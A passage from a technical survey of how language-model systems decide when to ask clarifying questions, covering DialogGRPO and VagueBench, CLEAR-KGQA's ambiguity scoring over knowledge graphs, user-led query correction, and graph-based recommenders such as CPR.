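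Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 would produce the same three advantages, even though the choice between those questions hardly matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias in ordinary GRPO, which gives larger advantages to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

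### Training without a live user

DialogGRPO then trains the model to imitate the candidate questions, with more weight on the better ones. At each node it maximises the average of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{A_e}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta(y_e \mid p)$$

over the candidates, where $y_e$ is the question, $A_e$ is its advantage, $p$ is the conversation so far and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the question. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the training on the best questions. With $\beta = 1$, the three questions in the example get weights of about 3.40, 1 and 0.29. The weights are never negative, so the model still imitates the allergy question a little, as it would with Refit.

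The formula comes from the same objective as DPO, with the advantage in place of the reward. Training on weighted examples approximates the model that best meets this objective. The approximation would be closer if the candidates came from the starting model instead of GLM-5.1.

Training needs no live simulated user because the graph already contains the user's replies. By the time training begins, the data is a fixed list of conversations, candidate questions and weights. Building the graph still takes many calls to GLM-5.1, but only once, not at every update. The disadvantage is that training never shows how a user would respond to the model's *own* questions. Much of ACT's benefit came from replies written by the model being trained.

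*Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes another offline method, Learn-to-Ask, which uses logs of experts' conversations. At each point in a conversation, the method treats what the expert later found out as the missing information. The target therefore reflects what an expert thought worth asking, whereas the target in VagueBench consists of whatever the user happened to write.

### Who asks, and when

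The table shows the main results. All the methods in the lower rows use Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Ask rate (%): intent-vague | Ask rate: fully vague | Ask rate: complete | Coverage: intent-vague | Coverage: fully vague | Coverage: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | – | 0.58 | 0.53 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | – | 0.60 | 0.52 | – |
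| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | – | 0.57 | 0.54 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| With an instruction to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on the best paths | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The three commercial models, instructed only to be a helpful assistant, asked clarifying questions in response to at most 10.8% of vague requests. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen that it could ask a question if necessary, its ask rate rose sharply, but about as much for complete requests as for vague ones. It asked about complete requests more often than intent-vague ones, so the instruction did not help it recognise when something was missing.

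*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a planning method that needs no training, had the same problem. The model starts with a list of possibilities, such as the diseases a patient might have, and proposes several questions. For each question it imagines a positive and a negative reply, works out which possibilities would remain, and continues with follow-up questions for up to three steps. The reward for a question is essentially its information gain. With eight equally likely diseases, a question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit, while one that singles out a single disease gains 0.54. The method then asks the question with the highest expected reward over the whole tree of questions and replies. Compared with direct prompting, it raised success rates by an average of 38.1% in relative terms across guessing games, simplified diagnosis and troubleshooting. In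 these tasks the solution is one item on a list, and the model nearly always has a reason to ask. The method is a poor fit for VagueBench because a request like "Palo Alto Japanese food" doesn't come with a list of possible meanings, and a complete request gives no reason to ask.

DialogGRPO is far better at separating vague requests from complete ones, but most of the improvement comes from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the highest-reward paths through the graphs was enough to make the model ask questions on 82.0% and 85.6% of the two kinds of vague request, and on only 6.4% of complete requests. Comparing questions within each node added about 6 points to the ask rates on vague requests. It also raised the facts recovered per question from 0.64 to 0.76 on intent-vague requests and from 0.80 to 0.87 on fully vague ones.

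The low ask rate on complete requests more likely comes from examples of direct answers, or from the original model's tendency to rarely ask, than from the group comparison. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the comparison, which they say discourages asking when every candidate question would gain little. The formula doesn't do this. If three questions all earn a reward of 0.1, their advantages are all zero and each gets a weight of 1, the same as an average question in any other group.

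The vague versions may also be easy to recognise by their style. A language model wrote them all by the same rules, and phrases such as "work on this article" are unusual in complete requests. A model trained on thousands of them could learn to spot the wording without judging what information it needs. AmbigSQL, the set of database requests that Chen and colleagues made by removing information, seemed to have the same weakness.

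### Did the questions improve the answers?

Compared with the original Qwen model, DialogGRPO raised coverage by 0.15 on intent-vague requests and by 0.29 on fully vague ones. But coverage also rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where nothing was missing and the model hardly ever asked questions. Training must therefore have changed how the model writes its answers, perhaps by teaching it to address each of the user's points explicitly. If that effect is about the same size for all three kinds of request, questions account for roughly 0.13 of the gain on fully vague requests and none of the gain on intent-vague ones.

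Other results support this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about only 8.8% of intent-vague requests, yet its coverage was 0.60, close to DialogGRPO's 0.64. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DialogGRPO and compared it with CollabLLM, which uses the same base model. On intent-vague requests, the DialogGRPO version asked 76.6% of the time and CollabLLM 3.2%, but their coverage was similar, at 0.61 and 0.59. Under the value rule, many of the DialogGRPO version's questions weren't worth the user's time. On fully vague requests, the difference in coverage was larger, 0.49 against 0.37.

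Even there, the questions take some effort to answer. A fully vague request leaves out about five facts on average. At 0.87 facts per question, recovering them all would take between five and six questions, which is a lot for a user who typed only a few words.

Removing the lookahead value from the reward lowered coverage from 0.64 to 0.58 on intent-vague requests and from 0.67 to 0.60 on fully vague ones, but hardly changed the number of facts recovered per question. A reward that only counts new facts evidently favours facts that are easy to get over those that matter for the answer. Removing the immediate gain lowered the number of facts recovered per question on intent-vague requests from 0.76 to 0.68.

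### Beyond VagueBench

The trained model's ask rate was much lower on AmbigQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions. It asked for clarification on only 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1% before training. The rate was 34.4% for a version based on Gemma 3, another 27-billion-parameter model, and 5.1% for GPT-5.4.

The models were also poor at choosing which questions to clarify. On the full development set, the F1 score for deciding to ask was 26.3 for Qwen and 44.7 for Gemma. Combined with the ask rates, these scores imply that about 68% of the requests Qwen asked about were ambiguous, and about 64% of those Gemma asked about. About 60% of the AmbigQA questions that Zhang, Knox and Choi used are ambiguous, so asking at random would probably have done almost as well. Training on requests with words removed seems to teach a model to notice missing words, but not when a complete sentence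 has two meanings.

On MultiWOZ, where the model has to complete tasks such as bookings, training raised Qwen's success rate from 11.4% to 24.7%, but Gemma's only from 15.1% to 17.8%. GPT-5.4 reached 39.9% without this training.

The simulated user is another limitation. It answers every relevant question briefly and correctly, and never loses patience, changes the subject or refuses. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their gains are probably an upper bound. The simulated user's preferences are also fixed before the conversation starts. A real diner might decide on a private room only after hearing what one costs, or give up on University Avenue when everything there is full. The graph can't represent either case, because its nodes can only gain facts from a fixed list. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses a different kind of graph, for testing instead of training. It gives each request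 several possible intents, so a question can earn credit for telling them apart.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published VagueBench results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as of early December 2026. Other tests suggest that how often models ask depends heavily on the setting. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), models search the web and have an explicit option to ask the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on at most 3.6% of vague requests in VagueBench, but at about 60% of the ambiguous points in this test. Claude Opus 4.7 asked at about 31% of them.

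How often a model asks questions also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on incomplete tasks in four agent programs, which manage a model's context and tools. Average ask rates were between 8.5% and 10.7% in three of the programs and 26.6% in the fourth.

Newer models don't always ask more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a person gives the model instructions, some of them ambiguous, for placing pieces. With text descriptions, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns and GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents, including one built on GPT-5.4, usually didn't detect when a request lacked key details. When they did, they tended to state an assumption and continue.

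The most recent models still ask questions fairly rarely. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds gave browser tasks to nine models. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other seven asked in 5% or fewer. Across all tasks, only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to make up for the incomplete requests.

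## Clarification in question answering over a knowledge graph: CLEAR-KGQA

Unlike the graph in DialogGRPO, which records what a chatbot has learned from one user, a *knowledge graph* stores facts about the world. A chatbot can search it to see what a question could mean before deciding whether to ask for clarification. The graph's nodes are mostly *entities*, such as Marie Curie, and its labelled links are *relations*, such as "award received". Wikidata and Freebase are large public knowledge graphs.

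### From a question to a query

To answer a question from a knowledge graph, a typical system finds the entity the question mentions and the relation it asks about, writes a formal query that combines them, and runs the query. *InteracSPARQL* (Jian, Dong and Özsu, 2025) gives the example of someone looking for a TV show that starred Rowan Atkinson, had four seasons and started in 1983. In SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs, each of these conditions becomes a line of the query, and another line restricts the results to television series. The database returns everything that meets all the conditions.

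In *Interactive-KBQA* (Xiong, Bao and Zhao, 2024), a language model carries out these steps with three tools. The first searches for entities by name and returns their descriptions. The second lists the relations around an entity and ranks them by how well they match a phrase, such as "play in film". The third runs queries. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has an answer, but it can't ask the user anything.

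Ambiguity can arise both when the system looks for the entity and when it looks for the relation. The question "What was Alice Walker famous for?" could refer to the American author or to a British fencer. Even if the user means the author, "famous for" could refer to her books, her awards or her profession. If the system chooses wrongly, the query still runs and returns a true fact, so the result may not reveal the mistake.

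Zhu, Shen and Zhang (2019), in *Learning to Answer Ambiguous Questions with Knowledge Graph*, estimated that about a third of the questions in two standard datasets were ambiguous in this way, meaning that the graph contained more than one plausible pair of entity and relation. In their subset of Freebase, the name "Malcolm X" matched 22 books, 14 music records, two films, a song and seven other items. However, a system should ask for clarification less often than these counts suggest. Several of the books may be editions of the same work, so a user asking for the author would get the same answer for any of them.

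### CLAQUA: an early dataset

*Asking Clarification Questions in Knowledge-Based Question Answering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLAQUA, a dataset of nearly 40,000 examples. In one example, the question is which programming language the developers of Midori used, but Midori is the name of both a web browser written in C and an operating system written in M#. The dataset tests whether a model can decide if a question needs clarification, write the clarifying question, and use the reply to pick the right entity and relation.

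CLAQUA also includes questions that look ambiguous but don't need clarification. In one conversation, the chatbot has just said that the Nile flows through Cairo, and the user asks, "Where is its mouth place?" "Its" could grammatically refer to the river or the city, but only the Nile has a mouth in the graph, so the chatbot can answer without asking.

However, a missing link may only mean that nobody recorded the fact. Marion, Nowak and Piccinno (2021), in *Structured Context and High-Coverage Grammar for Conversational Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, point out that Wikidata has a "birth name" for Marie Curie but none for Pierre Curie. This difference is a useful hint about which Curie a user means, even though Pierre had a name at birth too.

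Xu and colleagues trained several small neural networks on each task. CLAQUA has two parts, one for single questions and one for follow-up questions. The best network correctly decided whether to ask in 86.6% of cases on one part and 80.5% on the other. The best scores for choosing both the entity and the relation after the user's reply were 60.8% and 76.0%. With two candidates for each, guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Xu and colleagues also scored the clarifying questions with BLEU, the overlap measure from CollabLLM's document task, but concluded that it was unsuitable because a good question can differ from the reference question.

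The dataset is also simpler than a real conversation. It supplies at most two candidate entities, so the model doesn't have to search for them. The user's replies come from four templates, such as "I mean the first one". *CLAM* (2022), which studies when language models should clarify factual questions, notes that CLAQUA can't test the whole process of deciding to ask, asking and then answering.

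### How CLEAR-KGQA measures ambiguity

*CLEAR-KGQA* (Wen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives Interactive-KBQA a fourth tool that lets the language model ask the user a question. It also adds a small program that calculates an ambiguity score after each search. If the score is above a threshold, the program adds a hint to the search results, such as "The entity may be ambiguous." The language model then decides whether to ask and writes the question itself.

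The score for entities starts with their popularity. If the search returns $N$ entities and entity $e_i$ has popularity $u_i$ in the graph, its prior probability is

$$P(e_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j}.$$

A language model then estimates how well the question $Q$ fits each entity's description. The measure is *perplexity* (PPL), which is lower when the model finds a text easier to predict:

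$$P(Q \mid e_i) \propto \frac{1}{\text{PPL}(Q, \text{description of } e_i)}.$$

Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(e_i \mid Q) \propto P(Q \mid e_i)\, P(e_i).$$

Finally, the program calculates the entropy of these probabilities and divides it by its maximum, $\log N$:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(e_i \mid Q) \log P(e_i \mid Q)}{\log N}.$$

The result is between 0, when only one entity is possible, and 1, when all are equally likely.

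Suppose the author is nine times as popular as the fencer, so their prior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If "What was Alice Walker famous for?" fits both descriptions equally well, the probabilities don't change and the score is 0.47. If the user instead asks, "Where did Alice Walker compete?" and the perplexity is 90 with the author's description and 10 with the fencer's, the fencer's better fit exactly offsets the author's popularity. Both probabilities are then 0.5 and the score is 1.0.

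(The formula in the paper also puts the final probabilities through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into probabilities. Taken literally, this would raise the 0.47 to 0.89, and no pair of candidates could score below 0.84. The examples here use the probabilities directly.)

The relation score is calculated in the same way, but uses the entity, a relation and a sample value, such as "Alice Walker, profession, novelist", instead of a description. Wen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 for entities and 0.8 for relations. In this example, the question about competing would therefore get a hint about the entity, but the question about fame would not.

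With two candidates, a score of 0.6 means the less likely one has a probability of about 15%, and a score of 0.8 means about 24%. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, these thresholds match the value rule with a penalty for asking of 0.15 for entities and 0.24 for relations.

The match no longer holds with more candidates, because dividing by $\log N$ makes the score depend on how many irrelevant results the search returns. Suppose it returns ten entities, of which three are equally likely and seven are impossible. A guess would be wrong two times out of three, but the score is only $\log 3 / \log 10 \approx 0.48$, so there is no hint. If the search had returned only the three plausible entities, the score would have been 1.

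Relations can have the opposite problem. Wen and colleagues found that Freebase has many relations with similar meanings, which push the score up. Asking a user to choose between two near-synonyms wastes a turn if both lead to the same answer. The system could check this by running both queries first, but the score doesn't account for the answers.

*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes a method for ordinary databases. The method generates several complete candidate queries, finds where they differ, and asks the user about the difference that should reduce entropy most. It then discards every query that conflicts with the reply. In CLEAR-KGQA, by contrast, the score only indicates that something may be ambiguous, and the language model chooses the question.

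### Higher scores, with help from the simulated user

Wen and colleagues tested CLEAR-KGQA on 300 questions from WebQSP and 600 from CWQ. WebQSP contains real queries from Google's suggestions, while CWQ contains more complex questions that people paraphrased from templates. Both datasets pair each question with a correct formal query for Freebase. The table shows average F1 scores for systems based on GPT models and on a fine-tuned open model.

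| System | WebQSP: GPT | WebQSP: open | CWQ: GPT | CWQ: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive-KBQA, no clarification | 71.2 | 58.5 | 49.1 | 45.7 |
| Interactive-KBQA, given the correct entity | 78.6 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 52.4 |
| Can ask, but gets no hints | 73.2 | 66.3 | 46.9 | 52.4 |
| CLEAR-KGQA | 83.0 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 55.9 |

CLEAR-KGQA beat the system without clarification in all four comparisons. On WebQSP it also beat the version that started with the correct entity, which suggests that clarifying the relation helped too. On CWQ, however, the GPT version of Interactive-KBQA scored 56.7 when given the correct entity, while CLEAR-KGQA scored 52.5. Wen and colleagues attribute this to CWQ's less ambiguous questions and to the additional tool, which gives the model more actions to choose from.

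The comparison between GPT models isn't quite fair, because CLEAR-KGQA used GPT-4o while the scores for Interactive-KBQA come from Xiong and colleagues' earlier tests with GPT-4 Turbo. The choice of model matters a great deal in this task, as the CWQ score fell from 49.1 to 13.4 when Xiong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 600 questions, the gain of 3.4 points on CWQ could also be due to chance.

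A better test of the score is to compare CLEAR-KGQA with the version that can ask but gets no hints, since both use GPT-4o. The hints added 9.9 points on WebQSP and 5.6 on CWQ. Hints about entities alone or relations alone added only 1 to 2 points on WebQSP, perhaps because questions like the one about Alice Walker need both kinds of clarification. But the results on CWQ depend on the measure. By exact match, which Wen and colleagues also report there, the GPT-4o version did better with only one kind of hint than with both, and the open model did better with no hints.

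The simulated user makes the task easier than it would be with a person, because it is given the correct formal query and so always has the entity and relation used in the dataset. For example, when the question is what Alice Walker was famous for, CLEAR-KGQA asks whether the user wants her works, awards or profession, and the simulated user replies, "I need the profession." A person might well say "her books", and the resulting answer would be wrong according to the dataset.

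The tests also provide little evidence about over-asking. Wen and colleagues used the conversations with GPT-4o to rewrite unclear questions, and 78% of WebQSP questions and 55% of CWQ questions needed rewriting. This suggests that the system asked about most requests, although Zhu and colleagues had found only about a third of the questions in WebQuestions, the source of WebQSP, to be ambiguous. In a trial on 100 questions, lower thresholds led to more clarifying questions and better answers, as expected with such a cooperative user. Wen and colleagues chose thresholds that limited the number of clarifying questions, but didn't test how many a person would accept.

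Many of the datasets' answers are also wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, judged only 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP answers and 49% of 300 sampled CWQ answers to be correct. For example, WebQSP gives the current president of Peru as Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, and its answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". If the 300 test questions have a similar error rate, a system can't score 83 without reproducing many wrong answers. Clarification may even help the system reproduce them, because a simulated user with access to the query for the Murray question could tell it that the answer should be a year.

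Clarification can't fix every mistake. Wen and colleagues examined 100 questions that both versions of their system got wrong. With GPT-4o, 29 of the errors came from leaving out a condition, such as "now" in the question about Peru, and 25 from failing to find the right relation. Another 18 came from misunderstanding how the graph was organised, such as following a relation in the wrong direction. In most of these cases the user's meaning was probably clear, but the system failed to turn it into a query.

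### What the graph adds and what it leaves out

A model that works from text alone has to generate other possible meanings itself. Retrieved text may not help, since *Knowing but Not Showing* found that it makes models less likely to ask. A search of the graph returns a separate entry for each person named Alice Walker, with a description that the model can reuse in its clarifying question. The graph also shows how popular each entity is and which relations it has, so the system can estimate which meaning is likely and rule out some that make no sense.

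Whether a question is ambiguous also depends on the graph. In Freebase, "famous for" led to relations for awards, works and profession. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a graph that was built from a language model's knowledge and has a "notableFor" relation. When someone asks "What is Budapest known for?", the system uses this relation without asking which kind of fame the user means. This assumes that the person who built the graph and the user have similar ideas of what counts as notable.

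CLEAR-KGQA can only consider meanings that the graph contains. Suppose a user asks about a local violinist called Alice Walker who isn't in Freebase. A clarifying question that offers only the fencer and the author can't lead to the right answer, although the user could reply "neither". If the graph contained only the author, there would be no sign of ambiguity. With one candidate, the entropy and its maximum are both zero, so the score is undefined, and the system would probably answer about the author. The tests don't cover this problem because every question comes with a query that the graph can answer.

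An empty result is easier to notice than a wrong one. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) give the example "Which authors does graphclust have?" The model treats graphclust as a publication, but the graph has no publication by that name, so the query returns nothing. The user then explains that graphclust is a software package, and the corrected query returns its author. If there had also been a publication called graphclust, the first query would have returned the wrong authors without warning.

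### Letting the user correct the query

In the system that Pusch and colleagues built, the language model writes a query, runs it and explains it in plain language, and the user can then request a correction. The system doesn't decide when to ask for clarification, so the user has to notice any ambiguity, but it also avoids interrupting someone whose question the model understood.

The researchers tested 14 language models on two graphs, with up to two corrections for each question. One graph covered mathematical software and publications, and the other held data from a long-term study of spotted hyenas in Tanzania. The researchers wrote the nine questions about software, and biologists wrote the five about hyenas before the hyena graph existed.

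| Correct queries, all 14 models | First attempt | After up to two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical software (126 attempts) | 68% | 83% |
| Hyenas (70 attempts) | 17% | 43% |

One hyena question asks what proportion of cubs had "philopatric" fathers, meaning males who stay in the clan where they were born. In one case the model checked whether each father's current clan was his birth clan. The researcher pointed out that a male could have left, fathered a cub and come back, and asked the model to check whether each father had ever changed clan. A clarifying question about the meaning of "philopatric" could have prevented this mistake, but only if the model had flagged its definition as doubtful.

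Other corrections would be much harder for an ordinary user. For a question about which authors had created the most software packages, the correction was that the "has author" relation was "the wrong way around". Noticing this requires understanding how the graph is organised. The study's first author wrote the corrections for the hyena questions and had detailed explanations of what the biologists meant. The results therefore show what the models can do with expert corrections, not how well a biologist would manage alone.

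User-led correction also depends on accurate explanations. Pusch and colleagues had five models from 2024 and early 2025 explain 90 queries about films, 75 of which contained deliberate errors. The models' one-sentence summaries were correct and complete for 52% to 77% of the queries, and they often left out a year specified in the query. A user who asked for films released after 2000 couldn't tell from such a summary whether the query included that condition.

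To make explanations more reliable, Jian and colleagues start with fixed rules that break a SPARQL query into its parts, turn each part into a plain sentence and replace codes such as "Q5398426" with names such as "television series". A language model then makes the text easier to read. This approach should make the explanation less likely to omit a condition, and the user can point to the part that is wrong.

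Asking a clarifying question first is more useful when the user is unlikely to notice a wrong answer. A user who wanted the author Alice Walker will immediately notice an answer about fencing and can correct it, but a wrong percentage of hyena cubs looks just as plausible as the right one. Few of these systems combine clarifying questions with later correction. *SAGA* (2026) builds on Interactive-KBQA and gives the model five actions, none of which is to ask the user. GPTKB 2.0 shows users the query behind each answer but didn't ask for clarification in its Budapest example. A system could do both by asking when plausible queries give different answers and otherwise stating its interpretation with the result, such as "Alice Walker, the American author: profession".

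## Choosing the next question by walking a graph: CPR and GPS

Conversational Path Reasoning (CPR) and GPS (Graph-guided Proactive Information Seeking) use the structure of a graph to choose the next question, whereas in CLEAR-KGQA the graph helps to reveal an ambiguity and a language model decides what to ask. CPR recommends things such as music by moving from one attribute the user likes to a related one. GPS turns the rules in a document into a graph, then removes parts of it as the user replies.

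### How CPR works

Recommendation systems usually infer what people like from their past choices. *Interactive Path Reasoning on Graph for Conversational Recommendation* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CPR, a system that asks them directly. CPR fills in fixed sentence templates, so it only has to choose what to ask and when to stop.

CPR's graph contains users, items such as musical artists, and attributes such as "rock". Links connect users to the artists they have listened to, and artists to their attributes. When a user called Tom asks for dance music, CPR moves from Tom's node to "dance" and then repeats three steps.

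The first step is *reasoning*, in which CPR scores the artists that could still suit Tom and the attributes it could ask about. Each user, artist and attribute has an embedding based on past listening. With $\mathbf{u}$ for Tom's embedding, $\mathbf{v}$ for the artist's and $P$ for the set of attributes he has confirmed, an artist's score is

$$s_v = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v} + \sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{v}.$$

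The score is high for artists that fit both Tom's past taste and what he has just said. An attribute's score depends on $w$, the share of the remaining artists that have it, with high-scoring artists counting for more:

$$-w \log_2 w.$$

Suppose eight artists with equal scores have the attribute "dance". Three of them also have "rock", six have "seen live" and all eight have "pop". These attributes score 0.53, 0.31 and 0, so CPR would ask about "rock".

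The usual entropy formula for a yes-or-no question has a second term, for "no". CPR can leave it out because it keeps all eight artists if Tom says no to rock, since he may not care whether the music is rock. If he says yes, only three artists remain, a gain of $\log_2(8/3) \approx 1.42$ bits. If all eight artists are equally likely to be the right one, the chance of a yes is 3/8, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits, which equals the score for "rock".

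In the second step, *consultation*, CPR either asks about the best attribute or recommends the ten best artists. A small neural network makes this choice from the history of Tom's replies and the number of artists left. The network learned by reinforcement learning with simulated users, with a reward of 1 for a successful recommendation, 0.01 for a question that got a yes, and −0.1 for a rejected attribute or recommendation.

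The third step, *transition*, happens only if Tom confirms an attribute. CPR then moves to that attribute and drops every artist that lacks it. If he says no, CPR stays where it is and can try another attribute.

### Why adjacent attributes are enough

CPR asks only about attributes *adjacent* to the current one, meaning the shortest path between the two passes through no other attribute. Typically, at least one artist has both attributes. This restriction rules out many questions without losing any useful ones. For example, if the user has accepted "dance" and no artist has both "dance" and "southern rock", a yes to "southern rock" would leave CPR with no artist to recommend.

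Walking the graph also makes the conversation more coherent. In one test, a user started with "metalcore", and CPR asked about "hardcore" and "post-hardcore" before recommending the right band. EAR, an earlier system without a graph, asked the same user about "alternative", "seen live" and "southern rock".

CPR's network also has an easier task than EAR's. EAR uses a single network to choose between recommending and asking about any attribute, which can mean more than 8,000 options. CPR's network only chooses whether to recommend or ask, because the scores have already determined the best attribute to ask about.

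Lei and colleagues tested the systems on data from the music site LastFM (1,801 users and 7,432 artists) and the review site Yelp (27,675 users and 70,311 businesses). Each dataset came in two versions, one with attributes that researchers had merged or grouped by hand and one with the original attributes. The simulated user had one target item and confirmed an attribute only if the item had it. The first figure in the table is the percentage of conversations in which the system found the item within 15 exchanges. The figure in brackets is the average number of exchanges, with failures counted as 15.

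| System | LastFM: 33 attributes | LastFM: 8,438 attributes | Yelp: 29 categories | Yelp: 590 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends without asking | 22.2 (13.5) | 63.5 (8.7) | 26.4 (12.6) | 18.9 (13.4) |
| Asks by a fixed entropy rule | 28.3 (13.9) | 66.9 (9.3) | 92.1 (6.6) | 39.8 (13.4) |
| EAR | 42.9 (12.9) | 59.5 (10.5) | 96.7 (5.7) | 18.2 (13.6) |
| CPR | 46.5 (12.9) | 70.9 (8.4) | 97.3 (5.7) | 48.9 (12.6) |

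CPR had the highest success rate in all four tests, and its lead over EAR was much larger in the two that used the original attributes. But in those two tests, the fixed entropy rule, which asks about the attribute with the highest entropy among the remaining items, also beat EAR. Any attribute of a remaining item is adjacent to the one the user last confirmed, so the rule satisfies CPR's restriction without using a graph. Much of CPR's lead over EAR therefore probably comes from picking attributes by entropy instead of training a network to choose among hundreds or thousands of options.

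Lei and colleagues also tested a version of CPR that kept the adjacency restriction but used a network like EAR's, which has to choose the attribute itself. This version did better than EAR, so the restriction helps such a network, but it generally did worse than the full CPR.

Asking questions helped much more on Yelp, which has 590 attributes, than on LastFM, which has 8,438. CPR's success rate was 30 points higher than that of a system that never asked on Yelp, but only 7.4 points higher on LastFM. The first attribute the user names is more specific in LastFM's larger set, which probably leaves fewer artists to choose from.

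### Users who aren't sure

CPR assumes that people know what they want and state it. *Vague Preference Policy Learning for Conversational Recommendation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a shopper who would be happy with several patterns of T-shirt. The system offers "solid" and "plaid", and the shopper clicks "solid". If the system then removes every other pattern, it excludes a plaid shirt that the shopper might have bought.

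Their own system, VPPL, gives every item a score above zero, so no item is ruled out. A click raises the scores of matching items, and its influence fades as the conversation continues. They compared VPPL with CPR on a version of the task in which users can have several items in mind and choose from up to two options at a time. Some simulated users had clear preferences, while others had no firm view on certain types of attribute, such as colour, and accepted or rejected those at random.

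| Success rate (%) | Yelp: clear | Yelp: vague | LastFM: clear | LastFM: vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | 45.2 | 32.2 | 68.8 | 59.6 |
| VPPL | 63.6 | 39.8 | 84.0 | 68.6 |

VPPL did better than CPR with both kinds of user, but its success rate fell further when preferences were vague (by 24 points against 13 on Yelp). Keeping every item as a candidate evidently improves recommendations, but vague preferences still reduce success. The vague setting also changes how systems are allowed to filter items, so not all of the drop comes from the users. Random replies are also a crude model of indecision, since someone who is unsure about colour may still lean towards black.

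More recent systems have language models write the questions. The system in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 300 films or products and a probability for each. A language model proposes questions with a few possible answers, and a planner simulates where each question could lead. The system recommends an item when its probability reaches 80% and the overall entropy is low, when only two items are left, or after at most five exchanges. It succeeded more often than other methods and took fewer turns. However, it still permanently removes items that contradict a reply, so one careless answer can eliminate the right film.

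A model can also learn a sensible order of questions without a planner. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start from a complete user profile, generate questions that the profile answers, and remove those answers from the profile one step at a time. The model learns to reverse this process by asking for the missing information. The researchers report that it became much better at asking "funnel" questions, which are asked in sequence to narrow down what the user wants.

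### Wishes that don't match an attribute

Descriptions like "original" have a less definite meaning than attributes like "plaid." *Let Me Clarify* calls them *soft attributes* and presents AttriFy, a system that helps users define them. The tests used student essays, but the same problem arises in recommendation when someone asks for an "interesting" film.

AttriFy first estimates how soft a description is. A language model writes ten ways of judging whether an essay fits it. For "well structured", one might be to look for a topic sentence in each paragraph. AttriFy converts the variety among the ten into a score from 0 to 100, which determines what happens next:

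- At 65 or above, it asks a clarifying question.
- Between 30 and 65, it proposes a small program that measures the attribute, then asks a clarifying question.
- At 30 or below, it proposes a program and invites the user to suggest something else.

These scores agreed fairly well with human judgements of softness, with a correlation of 0.74 across 50 descriptions.

But clarification often failed to make the descriptions more precise. In a study with 32 people, softness rose from one reply to the next in 46% of cases and fell in 48%. One participant explained that "strong reasoning" meant empirical evidence, credible peer-reviewed sources and a way of integrating the findings. The softness score rose from 39 to 62, perhaps because each new requirement could be measured in several ways.

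The participants also used a chatbot that proposed programs after every reply. They did not rate AttriFy significantly better than the chatbot at helping them express what they meant. For a similar task, 12 said they would choose AttriFy and 16 the chatbot, but most people with a preference picked the system they had used second. Participants accepted about 90% of the attributes from each system, even though 63% of the programs relied on fixed lists of words, so acceptance is weak evidence that a program measured what the user had in mind.

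One participant complained that AttriFy kept asking how to tell whether an essay was good, and blamed its "fundamental absence of taste". People can often recognise originality without being able to define it, so showing them a few examples may work better than asking another question. A recommender can do this easily, which makes it useful that CPR can recommend items before it has asked all its questions. When a user rejects a list, though, CPR learns little except not to offer those items again.

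### GPS: turning rules into questions

Answers about official rules depend less on the user's taste. Suppose that, according to a government website, people can get a heating grant if they receive a state pension, and anyone else needs both an income below £15,000 and a child under five. A user asks, "Can I get the heating grant?" With *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system finds the relevant page and gives it to a language model, which writes the answer. But the page doesn't describe the user's circumstances, so the model has to guess them, list the conditions or ask the user.

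Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GPS*, train a language model to turn the rules in retrieved documents into a DAG, the same kind of loop-free graph that DialogGRPO uses. The system then works through the graph and prunes it after each reply. For the heating grant, the inner nodes could be the three conditions and the end nodes the two possible answers:

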